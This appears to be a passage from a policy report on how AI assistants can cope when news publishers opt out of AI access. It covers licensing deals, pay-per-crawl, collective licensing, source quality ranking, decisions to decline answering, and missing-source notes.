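An AI company can pay to regain access to the pages of a publisher that has opted out, if the publisher accepts its terms. If the two sides don't agree, the company can rank the remaining pages more carefully to choose better replacements. It can also have the assistant decline to answer or warn users about missing sources, so that poor sources mislead fewer people.

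### Licences that cover answers

To give this week's egg price, an assistant must be able to retrieve new articles, or receive them directly, and use them in its answers. A licence to train a model on old articles isn't enough. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of news publishers' deals and lawsuits, includes deals that cover new articles.

| Publisher | AI company | What the assistant can use | Reported payment |
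|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | Meta | New and archived articles from its American and British titles | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | Summaries and short excerpts, in Alexa and other products | $20–25 million a year |
| Reach, a British newspaper group | Amazon | Articles as a source for Alexa's answers | Depends on use |
| *Le Monde* | Perplexity | Articles, with links, but not for training | Not given |
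| Associated Press | Google | A live news feed for Gemini | Not given |
| More than 500 publications | Prorata | Articles for answers in its Gist.ai search engine | Half the revenue from answers that use them |

Some of these fees also pay for training, so they don't show what access for answers alone is worth. Publishers signed more deals in November 2026. Condé Nast agreed a multi-year licence with Meta, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) identifies the Associated Press as the first news publisher Anthropic has paid.

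Each licence restores access for only one company's products. USA Today Co. has deals with Meta, Perplexity and Microsoft but is suing OpenAI. CNN has signed with Meta and Google but is suing Perplexity. Two people who ask different assistants the same question may therefore get answers from different news outlets, depending on which publishers each AI company has paid.

Lawsuits could also make opt-outs more effective. Tobitt reports that News Corp is suing Brave for allegedly scraping its articles and selling them to AI companies. Brave's search index supplies Claude, according to FDD. A group of American newspapers, including the *New York Times*, has also sued Brave. If the publishers win, assistants that rely on outside indexes may lose articles they can reach today, and a licence would become more valuable.

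A licence can also fail because the assistant uses the articles poorly, as ChatGPT did with the *San Francisco Chronicle* in the Tow Center's test. The assistant still has to find the right article and report it correctly.

### Small and local publishers

A local newspaper may be the only source on a scandal in its town, but it is unlikely to get a $50 million contract. OpenAI favours big companies. An industry figure told the Reuters Institute that it appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, but it has deals with *The Guardian* and the magazine publisher Future in Britain, and with India's two largest newspaper groups. Even a deal may bring in little money. Future called its payment from OpenAI "not financially material".

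Google's licensing preferences could also leave out many small publishers. Press Gazette reports that Google thinks deals for "specialised, non-public" content are the most likely to last. A local newspaper's articles are often public, and an AI company may see no reason to pay for pages it can already crawl.

Small sites that stay open to AI programs don't need a licence to be cited. The sites most at risk of being left out of answers are those that have opted out without the AI company noticing or caring. Some of their owners may not have chosen to opt out, because Cloudflare blocks certain AI programs by default. Telling them about the setting could bring more useful pages back into answers than another contract with a national newspaper.

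Marketplaces and trade-body agreements reduce the cost of dealing with many small publishers. Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace pays according to use, and Copilot is its first buyer. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, lets its members opt into agreements it has negotiated with Prorata and Bria, a maker of visual AI tools. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Perplexity has set aside $42.5 million for publishers through its Comet Plus subscription, which it will divide partly by how often their work appears in answers.

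The Internet Licensing Collective goes further by selling one licence for all of its members' content. More than 3,000 media brands take part, according to 久遠 (2026) on the Japanese trade site Media Innovation. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to buy the licence, for its AI search engine Scout. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that publishers of any size can join and that the fee rises with the buyer's revenue. A start-up can therefore afford the same content as a large company.

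The collective hasn't said how much Yahoo pays. Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, used an economic model to estimate that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, but no AI company has agreed to pay such a share. Yahoo, the first customer, helped develop the collective's technical standard, so whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic buys a licence will be a better test of the collective. Crowell & Moring warns in *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* that collective licences may also raise competition-law problems.

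### Whether Google's deals prevent opting out

Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, writes that Google has "reportedly threatened" to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opt out of AI Overviews. Her source is a report in the *New York Post*. On that account, a publisher can opt out but may have to give up the deal. Press Gazette ran the article on 8 July 2026 with the subheading "New Google deals mean publishers can't opt out of AI indexing," which is a stronger claim than the article itself makes.

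PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) describes similar pressure, based on an article in The Information that cites an unnamed source. Google reportedly asks publishers in the pilot for broad rights over their content, which could include the right to train AI on it. Publishers that don't join will eventually lose the annual fee they get for appearing in Google News, because Google plans to end that programme.

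In *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Erickson says that the pilot includes more than 200 publications and pays for "enhanced content rights", but doesn't say whether participants may opt out of AI Overviews. The available evidence supports reports of a financial penalty for opting out, but doesn't show that contracts forbid it.

Google also runs the AI contribution pilot, a separate scheme that publishers can leave at any time. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that the pilot pays when a page "significantly" contributes to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. The pilot has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than large ones. About 100 digital publishers were receiving payments, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for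 AI Overviews*.

If Google makes its news deals conditional on publishers staying in AI Overviews, that would keep some reliable pages in its answers but make it harder for those publishers to bargain by threatening to leave. The CMA's ban on demoting publishers that opt out applies to search results, so it may not stop Google from withholding payment from them.

### A price for each fetch

Payment per fetch avoids negotiation because the publisher's server states a price when a crawler asks for a page. Cloudflare began a private test of such a system, called pay per crawl, in July 2025. At launch it worked like this:

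1. The crawler requests a page and signs the request, so that Cloudflare can confirm which company sent it.
2. Cloudflare checks whether the publisher lets that crawler in for free, charges it or blocks it.
3. If the publisher charges and the crawler hasn't offered enough, Cloudflare returns a "Payment Required" message with the price instead of the page.
4. The crawler can repeat the request and accept the price, or give up. It can also save a step by including the most it will pay in its first request.
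5. If the offer is high enough, Cloudflare returns the page and records the charge. It later collects the money from the AI company and passes it to the publisher.

Charging crawlers for access is stronger than a robots.txt request because crawlers that don't pay are blocked. But the system only works on bots it recognises. A fetcher that looks like an ordinary browser, as xAI's did in the tests with secret codes, may get the page without being charged.

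Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the standard behind the Internet Licensing Collective, lets a publisher state its terms in a form that software can read. A line in robots.txt points to a file with the terms. According to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*, a publisher can offer its pages for free, in return for credit, by subscription, or for a price per crawl or per answer. A crawler that accepts the terms can obtain a licence and show proof of it when it requests a page. The publisher's server can turn away crawlers that don't show proof, but a publisher that only posts its terms still relies on crawlers to comply.

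RSL has many supporters but few known customers. The RSL Collective (2025) published version 1.0 on 10 December 2025 with endorsements from more than 1,500 organisations. Endorsing it took little effort, and many of the endorsers are publishers that hope to be paid. Yahoo signed the first commercial licence 11 months later. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, lists the enforceability of RSL licences as an open question.

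The IETF's vocabulary for AI preferences lets publishers state what they want, but it doesn't set a price or block anyone, and its treatment of grounding is still unsettled. Meanwhile, more than 40 organisations, including the *New York Times*, Agence France-Presse and *The Economist*, have joined SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

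#### Why stored copies reduce the payment

Per-fetch pricing pays the publisher each time an assistant collects a page, but one copy can serve many users. If a newspaper charges one cent per fetch and 1,000 people ask an assistant about its egg report in a day, the newspaper could earn only one cent if the assistant reuses a single copy.

| How the assistant handles the page | Most fetches in a day | Newspaper earns |
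|---|---|---|
| Fetches it again for every user | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Keeps each copy for 30 minutes | 48 | $0.48 |
| Keeps one copy for three days | 1 | $0.01 |

The storage times are close to those Chen and colleagues measured for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the price and number of users are invented. Publishers can use existing web instructions to specify how long a service may reuse a copy, but not how many answers the service may write from it. A publisher could raise its price to make up for this, but it would have to guess how many people each copy will serve.

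A price per answer would solve that problem, but the publisher can't see the answers, so it would have to trust the AI company's count or pay someone to audit it.

Charging for good pages could make answers worse. If a newspaper costs one cent and a spam site is free, an AI company has a financial reason to use the spam site. Peyronnet points out that a price favours quality only if the company can estimate what each page is worth and refuses to pay more than that.

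### Paying for a page's contribution

Some payment schemes try to measure how much each source contributes to an answer. In the Internet Licensing Collective's scheme, payments depend on how much of a publisher's content an answer uses and whether the answer credits the publisher, according to Deck's excerpt (2026) from the Digiday article on the Yahoo deal. Content used only to check a fact might earn less. In its contribution pilot, Google shows publishers a monthly total but doesn't explain how it calculates the figure, so they can't check it.

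Peyronnet recommends the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. To calculate it, you add the sources one at a time in every possible order, note how much each one improves the answer, and average each source's improvements across all the orders.

Suppose an answer about eggs would be worth 8 points with only the newspaper's report, 4 with only the ministry's bulletin, and 10 with both. The newspaper adds 8 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 7. The ministry adds 4 or 2, so its share is 3.

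Now suppose a portal has copied the newspaper's report word for word. Whichever version arrives second adds nothing. Averaged over all six orders, the shares are:

| Source | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 7 | 3.7 |
| Portal's copy | Not present | 3.7 |
| Ministry | 3 | 2.7 |

The copy doesn't improve the answer, but it takes half of what the two versions earn together and a little of the ministry's share. A payment scheme like this could therefore reward sites for copying newspapers, unless it identified the original and grouped the copies with it. Licensed portals would need different treatment, since they have already paid for the article.

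### Ranking sources by quality

An assistant's maker can also give reliable sites more weight when ranking pages. If a newspaper has opted out, this can help a ministry or another newspaper take its place instead of a spam site, but it doesn't bring back the missing newspaper.

The evidence that ranking pages by quality works is indirect. Careful ranking could explain why Perplexity's referrals in Zhou, Proserpio and Goli's data stayed fairly factual as publishers left, but so could users' choices about which links to click. In the Stanford study of fact-checking, chatbots struggled even with credible sources, which suggests a limit to what better ranking can do. Neither study changed how an assistant ranks pages. A direct test would give the same assistant the same pages, with and without weighting them by quality, and count the errors in its answers.

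An AI company that relies on published ratings has to decide how its assistant should treat unrated sites, which supplied about half of the sources for Grossman and colleagues' political questions. Treating them as unreliable may demote a specialist journal or small newspaper that no one has rated, while treating them as average gives a new spam site the same starting score as the journal.

The more serious objection is that ratings give a few people a lot of power over what the public reads. If several assistants used the same rating, one low score could make a site hard to find in all of them. Many people would also disagree with some of the raters' judgements, such as NewsGuard's low score for MSNBC or FDD's treatment of Al Jazeera, and some would suspect political bias.

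This is a good argument against letting one rater decide, but it doesn't give assistants a neutral alternative. Ranking by popularity favours large companies, and ranking by relevance alone can favour whoever writes a page to match the question. An assistant could reduce the danger by combining several ratings, publishing its criteria and giving sites a way to appeal. It could also use ratings only to choose between pages that make conflicting claims. A low-rated site with the only report on a subject could then still appear, with a warning.

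### Declining to answer

If every good source is missing, the assistant can say it doesn't have enough reliable information. Whether that is better than answering depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that the answer is right. If a right answer does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does c units of harm, answering is better than declining when p is greater than c / (1 + c). For the price of eggs, a mistake might do half as much harm as a right answer does good, so the assistant should answer if it is more than 33% likely to be right. For a drug dose, a mistake might do 20 times as much harm as a right answer does good, so the assistant should answer only if it is more than about 95% likely to be right.

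NewsGuard's audits give a rough idea of what happens when chatbots stop declining to answer. Between August 2024 and August 2025, non-answers fell by 31 percentage points, while repeated false claims rose by 17 points and debunks by 14. If these answers replaced the non-answers, the change was worthwhile only if the harm from a repeated false claim was less than about 80% of the benefit from a debunk. This evidence is only suggestive because the claims and the models both changed over the year, but it shows why developers shouldn't judge an assistant by how rarely it declines.

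Google may already hold back AI Overviews when the facts are unsettled. Grossman and colleagues found overviews for 93.8% of their questions about politicians but only 8.1% of trending searches. The rate was 4.8% for searches that had started trending within the previous five days and 12.7% for older ones. They suggest this could be a safeguard against misinformation. Search length could also play a part, since trending searches are often a few keywords and Google shows fewer overviews for short searches in general. But a safeguard better fits the difference between newer and older trends, which search length wouldn't obviously explain.

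Google can leave out an AI overview with little harm to the user, who still gets the ordinary search results, including newspapers that have opted out of its AI features. A chatbot that declines to answer may leave the user with nothing, so it should at least link to places that might have the answer. It also has to detect that its sources are inadequate, which is difficult if the only page it finds is spam written in a confident tone.

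### Telling users what is missing

An assistant could also add a note to its answer, such as "A local newspaper has reported on this, but I could not read its article." The user would then know to treat the answer with caution and where to look for more. The newspaper's site might get a visit, so this is one of the few options that could help both the user and the publisher without a payment.

Chen and colleagues found that xAI's service reads only the first half-megabyte of a page and skips the rest without notifying users. If the figure the user needs is near the end of a long report, the answer can be incomplete even though the publisher allowed access.

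An assistant can most easily tell the reader that a source is missing when it finds the title in an index but can't open the page. This is much harder when the publisher has kept the page out of the index, because the assistant may not know the page exists. A title can also mislead, since an article called "Why eggs cost so much" might be ten years old or a restaurant review.

If a note about missing pages appeared under every answer, people would soon stop reading it. An AI company might also use such notes to blame publishers for errors that its own ranking caused. The note should therefore appear only when the missing page seems important and nothing comparable was available, and it should distinguish a publisher's opt-out from a paywall or a technical fault.

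None of the studies described so far tests whether these notes help. A company could test the notes by showing them to a random half of the users who ask questions with missing sources. It could then compare how many people in each group open the newspaper's page and how many believe a false claim from the answer. The second measure matters more, because a note could attract clicks without correcting anyone's beliefs.

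### Peyronnet's seven mechanisms

In Peyronnet's model, publishers leave the open web as AI search captures more of the value of their pages. Peyronnet proposes seven ways to keep the open web alive, and the first two require action only from the AI company.

| Mechanism | Who acts | What it should do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee sources a minimum amount of traffic | AI company | Return more value to publishers | Costly for one company if its rivals don't follow |
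| Answer the question but leave the full data on the source's page | AI company | Return more value to publishers | The same |
| Pay for each crawl | AI company and publisher | Keep the best publishers open for longer | A high price doesn't prove high quality |
| Pay for a licence according to new output | AI company and publisher | Fund new pages | Could reward quantity over quality |
| Pay each source for its contribution to an answer | AI company and publishers | Give publishers income from answers | Contributions are hard to measure |
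| Bargain collectively | Publishers | Make the threat to leave credible | Doesn't settle how to divide the money |
| Give machine-readable terms legal force | Regulator | Let publishers set conditions for access | Needs rules that someone can enforce |

Peyronnet argues that no single mechanism is enough. Payments can keep publishers open, but they don't remove the competitive pressure on AI companies to answer more questions themselves. In his numerical example, which uses invented inputs, a single company that plans for the long run captures about 54% of the value of publishers' pages. The figure rises to 62% with two companies and 69% with five, close to the 74% at which the open web starts to die out. He therefore wants companies to limit what they take as well as pay for it.

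His model also gives regulators a reason for caution, because making it easier to opt out without giving publishers any other choice causes the best ones to leave sooner. A control like the one the CMA required could have that effect if publishers can only stay in for free or leave. Peyronnet proposes adding conditional access, so that a publisher can ask for credit or payment instead of refusing. He hasn't yet included that choice in the model, so its benefit remains a reasoned guess.

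### A short checklist

An assistant maker should:

- Record which relevant pages the assistant couldn't open and why, and tell users when nothing comparable was available.
- Test which missing publishers cause the most errors, and approach those first, even if they are small.
- Count how many answers each stored copy serves, and let publishers audit the count.
- Require stronger evidence before answering questions about health, law or elections, and offer links when the assistant declines.

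A publisher should:

- Decide separately about training, search indexing and live fetching, then check that robots.txt, the server and the hosting company's defaults all match the decision.
- Ask before signing a licence whether it covers answers, pays for reused copies and limits the right to opt out.
- Consider leaving corrections and urgent safety information open to assistants, whatever it does with the rest of the site.

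A regulator should:

- Require AI companies to measure accuracy with and without the publishers that have opted out, especially on questions with few good sources.
- Find out whether payments depend on giving up an opt-out, by reading the contracts.
- Make clear when small publishers may bargain together without breaking competition law.
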